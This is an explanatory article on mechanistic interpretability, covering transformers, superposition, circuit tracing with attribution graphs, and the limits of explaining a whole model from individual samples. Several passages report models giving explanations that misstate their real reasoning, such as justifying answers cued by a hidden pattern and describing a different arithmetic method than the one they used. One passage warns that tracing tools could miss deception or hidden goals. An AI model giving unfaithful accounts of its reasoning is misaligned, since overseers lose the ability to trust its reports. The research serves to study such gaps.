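# What samples of an AI model's internal reasoning can and cannot tell us about the whole model

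## What a sample of internal reasoning is, and what complete understanding would require

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers can copy it, run it and inspect every number in it, but they still cannot explain how it does most of what it does. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by working backwards from the trained network to a description that a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover readable code from a compiled program.

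Much of the field's evidence consists of samples, which are either records of a model's internal activity on one or a few inputs, or excerpts of the reasoning a model wrote before answering. Whether we can understand the whole model by combining samples depends on what they contain and on what we mean by understanding.

### How a transformer produces the next token

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96). A final step, the unembedding, converts the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The model uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the input and repeats the process.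 Each run from the input text to the next token is called a forward pass.

The layers do not hand a finished product from one to the next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the list of numbers at each position as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At any depth, then, the stream is simply a sum:

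stream = embedding + everything the earlier layers have written

Two sorts of layer take turns. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and the output of one head at position *i* is

output(*i*) = W_O × Σ_j A(*i*, *j*) × W_V × stream(*j*)

Here A(*i*, *j*) is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, the matrix W_V determines what the head reads from position *j*, and W_O determines how it writes the result. The head computes the weights A separately, by comparing the contents of the two positions, so one can explain what a head copies without explaining where it attends.

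The other type, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, work within a single position. They contain the neurons, the network's basic computing units. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds an amount based on the result back to the stream. An activation is any number or list of numbers that a part of the network produces in a forward pass.

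*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how attention layers work together. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after a second "Aunt", even a small model with two attention layers can predict "Sally" as the next word. A head in the first layer writes into the stream at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". A head in the second layer, working at the later "Aunt", finds the position with this information and copies "Sally" into the prediction.

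That chain of parts is a pathway, and it is never the only one. Because every layer adds to the stream, the model's equations can be expanded into a sum with one term for each pathway from input to output. The shortest pathway skips all the layers and contributes only crude facts about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With its attention weights held fixed, a model with two attention layers of twelve heads each and no neurons has 169 pathways, of which one is direct, 24 go through a single head and 144 go through a pair of heads. Large models can't be broken down this simply because they have a great many neurons, which apply a nonlinear function, so the contributions no longer just add up.

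### Why a full record is still hard to read

The people who run a model can record every activation in a forward pass, but they don't have a key for interpreting those numbers.

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, so that each new number is a mixture of the old ones, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore little reason to expect the five-hundredth number to stand for anything in particular. Neurons are a better place to start, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing them in the same way would generally change the model's behavior.

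In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described thousands of hours spent studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They found some neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dog heads in any pose. From this work they made several claims, which they labelled speculative. They proposed that networks consist of features, each of which stands for something meaningful and corresponds to a direction (a particular mixture of neurons in a layer). They also proposed that features connect to form circuits, which carry out recognisable computations such as detecting a car from its wheels and windows.

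The same network contained a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make circuits much harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection represents 25 possible relations, too many to consider one by one.

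The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in tiny networks trained to compress a list of artificial features through a narrower layer and then recover the list. With five features and a layer that held two numbers, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest if the features were often active. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more of them, with some interference between them.

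Rarity matters because the network can misread features that are active at the same time. Suppose the five features are arrows spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and the network reads a feature's strength by measuring along its arrow. One active feature of strength 1 then also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and treating anything below zero as zero. But if two features are active with an inactive one between them, the inactive one gets 0.31 from each side and still has a positive reading after the subtraction. The two active features partly cancel each other, and their readings fall to zero. The method therefore works only if such combinations are uncommon.

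Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, would clearly be useful to large language models. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Still, Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see ample evidence for superposition in neural networks but note that a principled account of why it arises has been missing. Researchers still dispute how well the hypothesis describes large models.

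If it is roughly right, the concepts are there but can't be found by looking at individual neurons. Researchers train a second model to extract the features. Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* recounts an early case in which a team at the AI company Anthropic studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small network, all of them polysemantic, and described the layer's behaviour using 4,096 features that each responded to a single concept.

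### What a sample contains, and what it leaves out

The most detailed kind of sample is a record of the model's activity on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) recorded this activity for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, using a more readable replacement model with 30 million features. They turned the records into attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that only about a hundred features are active at each token, so a ten-token prompt would involve at most about a thousand of the 30 million features, or one in 30,000.

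A sample of a model's internal reasoning is like a traffic reading, which shows which roads were busy at one moment but not the road map or the reasons for the journeys. Researchers can study a network more thoroughly than anyone can study traffic, though. They can record every activation, while no city has a sensor on every street, and nobody can close a road and rerun the same morning. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Scientific American that work on artificial networks allows experiments "that neuroscientists would only dream of", because researchers can alter any part and repeat the run millions of times.

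Even a perfect record of a model's activity leaves out the features that stayed inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question it should have declined, part of the explanation is that a feature for declining did not fire. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams omit inactive features unless a researcher already suspects which ones to add.

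A second, narrower kind of sample is a readout, which translates the activations in one layer, or part of one layer, into something legible. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built a readout called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream shifts the model's present and later outputs, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. For a new activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

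The lens gives a real but selective view of the model's internals. It finds only concepts that fit into a single token, its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it cannot express most of the model's features. A list of words at one layer also does not show how they got there or what later layers did with them.

Other readouts produce whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe an activation in ordinary prose. These descriptions are much easier to read, but as Anthropic acknowledges, nobody can check them directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Instead, the team tested how well a second copy of the model could reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries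 information about the activation, but not that the text is true.

Another kind of sample is written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. People can read it without special tools. It is also arguably part of how the model reaches its answer, since each token goes back into the input, where later forward passes can use it. But the model runs a full forward pass to produce each token, and the text shows only the result of that computation.

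The text can also mislead. Scientific American describes a 2023 experiment in which Sam Bowman and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions to which the answer was always A. On the next question, the models usually chose A, whether or not it was correct, and justified it with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Explanations that a model gives afterwards can mislead in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel pathways, one of which estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the standard method of carrying the one.

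### Local explanation and complete understanding

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one output on one input. Ameisen and colleagues use "local" in a fairly exact sense. Their best replacement for a small 18-layer model, when run on its own, picks the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, and they copy the original's attention weights for that prompt. The corrections and attention weights differ for every prompt, so the result is valid for the prompt it was built on.

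They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with a simpler one that agrees with it at a chosen point. Near *x* = 3, the line 9 + 6(*x* − 3) closely approximates *x*². At 3.1 it gives 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. At 10 it gives 51 instead of 100, an error that can't be predicted from the fit at 3.

Complete understanding would require an account of the model's mechanisms good enough to predict its behaviour on inputs that nobody has yet examined. Anyone with a copy of the model can predict its output perfectly by running it, but this explains nothing and works only for inputs that somebody thinks to try. Nobody could try them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten tokens. The account also has to make predictions, because otherwise it might be plausible but wrong without anyone noticing. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues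 hoped that reverse engineering might one day help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built, but judged the field "a very long way" from fully reverse engineering even the large models of that time.

### Three gaps between a sample and the whole

What separates a local explanation from complete understanding is really three separate shortfalls, and they call for different remedies.

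Some of the computation on the sampled prompt itself remains unexplained. The corrections that Ameisen and colleagues add appear in their diagrams as error nodes, which influence other parts but which no one can interpret. Their method also doesn't explain attention. For the Aunt Sally text, it traces "Sally" in the answer back to "Sally" in the input, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing to explain. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that even those successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Better tools could narrow this gap even if no one sampled more prompts.

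Better tools would not tell us what happens on other prompts. A flawless account of one answer could describe a mechanism that the model uses everywhere, or one that it uses for that wording and little else. Lindsey and colleagues therefore present their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a given context and may operate in others. In about half the poems they examined, they found signs that the model plans its rhymes in advance. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the tool may have missed the plan, and we can't tell which from the samples. Learning how widely the model uses a mechanism requires studying more prompts and comparing them.

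The remaining gap concerns conditions that no one has sampled, so more prompts of the same sort do little to close it. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are among the most thoroughly studied neurons. Olah and colleagues tested them with natural, synthetic and rotated images, worked out the detection procedure from the connections, and then set the connections by hand and got much the same behaviour. They still could not rule out that some rare, quite different stimulus also makes the neurons fire.

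The tools used to study language models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly everything in their diagram over the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from. That failure was at least visible, but they warn that a replacement model could reproduce the original's activations without any error on all its training text and still have learned a function that differs from the original's on unfamiliar inputs.

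## Case studies: tracing a single prompt through a model

Some of the most detailed local explanations of a large model's answers come from circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025. It starts from one prompt and one output token and works backwards through the features that produced the token. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method and measure its accuracy, mostly on a small 18-layer research model. In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

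### Replacing neurons with features

A diagram made of neurons would be hard to read if most of them respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original model's MLP layers using features. Each feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream there. If the weighted sum it computes passes a threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to the imitated output of its own layer and of every later one:

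imitated output(layer *k*) = Σ activation(*f*) × write(*f*, *k*), summed over all features *f* in layers 1 to *k*

Here write(*f*, *k*) is the list of numbers that feature *f* adds at layer *k*.

A simpler design, the per-layer transcoder, lets each feature write only to its own layer. The cross-layer version gives shorter explanations, because models often repeat a signal from layer to layer to keep it strong. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer.

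Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ over layers ‖imitated output − true output‖²

sparsity loss = λ × Σ over features tanh(*c* × size of the feature's writes × its activation)

The reconstruction loss grows when the imitation is inaccurate, and the sparsity loss grows with every active feature. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, each strongly active feature adds about the same amount to the sparsity loss, set by λ. Without this penalty, training could produce an accurate imitation that uses too many features at each token for anyone to interpret. If λ were very high, few features would be active and the imitation would be poor. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 of the 30 million features are active at each token. In the largest one for the 18-layer model, the average is 88 of 10 million.

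Neither loss rewards a feature for being understandable to people, so researchers have to judge that afterwards by looking at the texts that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.

### Building the graph for one prompt

The team builds the replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the original MLP layers. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the team corrects them separately for each prompt. The resulting local replacement model keeps the attention weights from the original run and the factors by which the model rescaled the residual stream. With those held constant, the direct influence of one feature on another can be calculated using only multiplication and addition.

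The attribution graph is a map of these influences. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likeliest output tokens, and the error nodes that stand for the corrections. Each connection, or edge, has a weight:

edge weight = activation of the source × connection weight from source to target

The connection weight covers every direct route between two features, through the residual stream or the fixed attention heads, but leaves out routes through other features. If a source has an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5, its edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the target's other edges are 1.5 and −1, the target receives a total of 2.5 and becomes active if that passes its threshold. A researcher can therefore calculate exactly how much each source contributed, at least in the local replacement model. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when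 it reaches one.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the team ignores the edges' signs, rescales each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1, and multiplies along each path to get its strength. If the matrix A holds the rescaled edges, A² holds the combined strengths of all two-step paths and A³ those of all three-step paths. The total influence of every node on every other is then

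A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The team keeps the nodes that together supply about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that supply about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds its graphs in much the same way, traces only the 7,500 most influential features.

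Researchers then label the features by hand and group related ones into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three features as one. They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that takes less human labour.

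Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature was for sums that end in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They made this mistake in arithmetic, where researchers can chart a feature's behaviour exactly, and they expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts such as refusal.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so it offers only hypotheses about the original model. The team tests these by changing features in the original, usually by multiplying the activations of a whole supernode by a negative number, and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to adjust the interpretation to fit the results.

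### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences. Lindsey and colleagues found both mechanisms in the graph.

In the two-step path, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features that promote "Austin", and both also raise the probability of "Austin" directly. The shortcut is a set of direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features.

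The interventions mostly supported this account. When the team inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. For a more demanding test, they traced the same question about Oakland and found a group of California features. When they activated these features on the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

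The team had not inhibited the Dallas features, so the direct connections to Austin were still available, but the model answered with the substituted state's capital. At the strengths used, the two-step path therefore outweighed that shortcut. The experiment doesn't measure how much each path normally contributes, because it pushed one group of features in the negative direction and artificially boosted another.

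Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several pathways on almost every prompt they examined. For example, when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model arrives at "basketball" partly through features specific to Jordan and partly through a general pathway that promotes naming a sport.

The Dallas result does not seem to depend on the transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the model's own neurons instead of learned features. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, including Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength altered the model's top answer.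 Agreement between two models and two kinds of unit is good evidence for the two-step mechanism. But the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they left the other 234 neurons out of the diagram.

### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can try a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 prompts in all, and plot where it responds. Diagonal stripes show that a feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid shows that it depends on last digits.

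For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum's approximate size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature that responds to that combination, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another pathway computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Neither pathway gives the answer alone. But if the size estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. Ameisen and colleagues also found a pathway of intermediate precision.

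The researchers call features that recognise a pair of digits, such as 6 and 9, lookup table features, and they show why a step like this is necessary. A feature adds up what it receives from each of the two numbers. Suppose one feature responded to every pair that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input for those two pairs equals its total input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute. If the input is positive for both of the first two pairs, it must be positive for at least one of the other two, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't go straight from separate digits to a general feature for the sum.

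When the team inhibited the features for approximate size, the last-digit pathway did not change. When they inhibited the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The interventions support the claim that the pathways are separate, but they don't support every detail of the account of how the pathways combine.

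The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

Still, this doesn't explain in general how the model adds. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several organisations reviewed the work on circuit tracing and described its graphs as "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes *x* + *y*. They also warn that transcoders can break up larger structures. Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Graphs of the same task show lookup tables instead,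 so they may describe individual sums correctly but miss the pattern that unites those sums.

### How well the graphs predict the model's behaviour

The examples above are all ones in which the interventions worked. For a more systematic check, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, switched off the features in each graph one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between these changes and the influence that the graph had predicted, where 1 would mean that the graph always ranked the effects correctly and 0 would mean no relation. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large, but a rank correlation does not show whether they get the sizes right.

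The method also guarantees some of the agreement. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention weights fixed during the interventions as well, so one feature's direct effect on another follows from the same connection weights they used to draw the edge. The informative cases are those where an effect has to pass through intermediate features.

The local replacement model matches the original model less closely over longer chains of layers. The team applied the same disturbance to both models and compared how it spread. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences compounded over further layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, while the size of the replacement model's response could become badly wrong. Larger transcoders did worse on size even though they reproduce the original's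 activations more accurately, so a more accurate reproduction does not necessarily give a better account of the mechanism.

In the per-layer graph of the Copenhagen analogy, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph has shorter paths and is easier to read, but it omits this exchange. If the exchange happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph represents the model less faithfully than the per-layer graph does.

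The team also has some freedom in how it intervenes. To change an answer, it often has to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero has too little effect. It usually tries several ranges of layers and reports the one with the largest effect. In the acronym example, reversing a feature that promotes A as the middle letter had little effect on the output, but pushing it to −5 times its original value had a visible effect. Such a test can confirm that a group of features can move the answer in the expected direction, but not how much the group contributed to the original answer.

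### What the coverage figures measure

Both papers give several figures for how much the method captures.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | Prompts on which the researchers gained satisfying insight | Informal estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 50% | Cases in which the replacement model, without corrections, picks the same next token as the original | Largest transcoder for the 18-layer model |
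| 21.7% | Squared error of the imitated MLP outputs, relative to the true ones | Largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| 0.80 (completeness score) | Share of the inputs to influential nodes that come from features or tokens, and not from error nodes | One graph from the 18-layer model |
| 0.61 (replacement score) | Share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without meeting an error node | The same graph |

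It would be tempting to read one of these as the percentage of the model that we understand, but none of them measures that.

The 25% estimate is a judgement by the tool's developers about prompts they picked, and they say the success rate is hard to quantify precisely. They counted a prompt as a success even if the graph explained only part of the answer.

The 50% match depends heavily on the test. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%, to exclude the easy ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts made for its own experiments, so we can't conclude that its replacement model is twice as good. A match also doesn't show that two models work the same way, since they can produce the same word through different computations.

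Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish mistakes that affect the answer from mistakes that don't. The original 18-layer model has an error of 11.5%, which is lower than Claude 3.5 Haiku's, but its replacement model is still wrong on half the test tokens.

The completeness and replacement scores are more informative. Completeness measures each step separately, whereas the replacement score counts only whole paths that are free of error nodes. Suppose a fifth of every node's input comes from error nodes. A researcher can then account for 80% of the influence one step back from the output, 64% after two steps and 51% after three. The scores of 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement come from a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". For the same prompt, a per-layer transcoder had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement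 score of only 0.37. Its paths are generally longer, so they are more likely to include an error node.

Pruning lowers the scores further, because the nodes that researchers remove then count as errors. For one acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with the 27 left by a stricter one. Making a graph small enough to read therefore loses a good part of the explanation. The diagrams in the papers are smaller still, since they leave out routine features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams, so no coverage figure exists for the version that most readers see.

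A more basic problem is that both scores count a feature as explained whether or not anyone knows what it stands for. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph leaves out nothing in the MLP layers, but it doesn't explain what those layers are doing.

Understanding how a model produced a single output token also takes time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, but validation takes longer. A single reply can contain hundreds of tokens.

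### Where the graphs miss the explanation

A graph can score well and still leave out the part that matters. When asked in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose B. The graph traces this answer to features on the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show why the model chose that option over the others, because the choice happens in the attention layers, which the method holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that respond to correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the researchers could only guess at how the model used them.

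In the scrambled request for malicious software, error nodes hid the explanation, probably because the prompt was so unlike the transcoder's training text. But error nodes can account for much of the computation even on ordinary text. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier study by Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from learned features in Pythia-70M, a small open model, for the task of matching a verb to its subject. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means roughly that a circuit keeps about a fifth of the model's preference for the correct verb when everything outside it is set to its average value. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the features they could interpret depended on computation they could not.

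Inactive features are harder still to find, because they leave no visible gap in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features for declining to answer by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking for features active in at least one of them. This works when somebody can guess the right comparison. For future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more general search for features that would become active if one other feature were switched off.

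### Explaining where the model attends

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. If we describe the two positions that a head compares as sums of features, its attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ activation(*a*) × activation(*b*) × weight(*a*, *b*)

where *a* runs over the features at the position that attends, *b* runs over the features at the position it might attend to, and each head has its own weights. There are also terms for biases and errors. With 100 active features at each position the sum has 10,000 terms, so the researchers list them by size and look at the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph.

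The number of possible chains of attention heads connecting two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. However, this method loses the simple arithmetic of the transcoder, and the influences that pass through MLP layers may hold even less well for other prompts.

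The new graphs trace the multiple-choice answer one step further back. Certain heads tend to attend to text that carries "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. The team confirmed this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option. But error nodes hid the contributions from the question, so the graphs don't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

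In the Aunt Sally text, the attention heads that copy "Sally" match names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what those heads could match, the model predicted generic aunt names. The team had to make this change in 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some attention heads respond when the object and colour in the question fit together, and others respond when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the colour of bananas and compares it with the one in the question, as might be expected. The earlier graphs could not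 have revealed the role of these heads because they held attention fixed.

An attention score is only part of the explanation. A model divides its attention among positions, so a full explanation would also have to cover why the other positions received less. For now, researchers have to look for those reasons by hand.

Others have tried to make the attention layers more readable. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces each attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Neuronpedia (2026), a public platform for interpretability research, has since added a tool that builds graphs with these heads and traces why they attend to particular tokens.

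*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that it uses less attention. After this training, researchers needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the influence in GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI. The graphs are much simpler, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

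### Newer tools and the return to neurons

Coverage has improved, at least on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The 2025 example scored 0.61 and 0.80, although the models and prompts differ. The transcoders still account for only 70–80% of the variation in the MLP outputs, so a graph can score 0.95 for completeness while 20–30% of that variation remains unreconstructed.

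Arora and colleagues question whether learned features are necessary at all. Neurons belong to the original model, so a graph made of them has no reconstruction errors. On the task of matching verbs to subjects, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. This seems to contradict Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but the two teams chose their neurons differently. Ameisen and colleagues kept the most active ones, while Arora and colleagues kept those with the most influence on the output and criticise the earlier paper for not trying this.

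More recent evidence is mixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". With both methods limited to between 10 and 100 active units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons and another did not.

Using neurons removes the error nodes, so the parts of the computation they stood for are no longer missing, but nobody has labelled the neurons that replace them. Arora and colleagues still hold attention fixed, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

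Different tools may also divide up the same computation in different ways. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a cross-layer transcoder to how GPT-2 compares numbers, which other researchers had already studied. Goodfire considers the method validated, but saw hints that such tools may represent mechanisms differently.

### What selected successes can prove

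Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. A prompt is more likely to yield a clear explanation if it is short, the decisive step happens in the MLP layers, and the transcoder has suitable features for that step. The published cases tend to leave out answers that depend on attention or on the absence of some feature, so they may make the model look tidier than it is.

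A single well-tested counterexample is enough to refute the claim that language models can only recite memorised associations, and the Dallas prompt is a good one. But one prompt can't establish how often Claude 3.5 Haiku takes two steps and how often it relies on the shortcut. To measure that, the researchers would need a set of prompts chosen before they knew which ones would work.

A few experiments have tested a mechanism on many prompts. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals and changed the strength of one neuron that promotes naming a capital. In most cases they could make the model name the state instead. Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and inserted features for a planned rhyme word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Both results show that a mechanism responds reliably when researchers manipulate it, but not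 how often the model uses it without interference. Measuring that requires detecting the mechanism in ordinary runs, where the tools often miss things.

For the same reason, failing to find a mechanism is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Lindsey and colleagues hope that circuit tracing will one day help check models for deception or hidden goals. But they warn that if their current method found no such mechanism, this should only slightly increase confidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would have missed it.

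## Intervention experiments: how many pathways one answer uses

Claude 3.5 Haiku needs both of its pathways to add 36 and 59, but for other answers either of two pathways might be enough alone. An attribution graph shows what each pathway contributed to one run, but to learn what would have happened without a pathway, researchers have to change the run.

### Switching parts off and copying activations

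The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the output of one part, such as an attention head, and measures how the answer changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the more general technique of overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives an example with three forward passes. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. It then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position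 copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation was sufficient to cause the shift in this context. If nothing changes, the information that separates the two answers was somewhere else.

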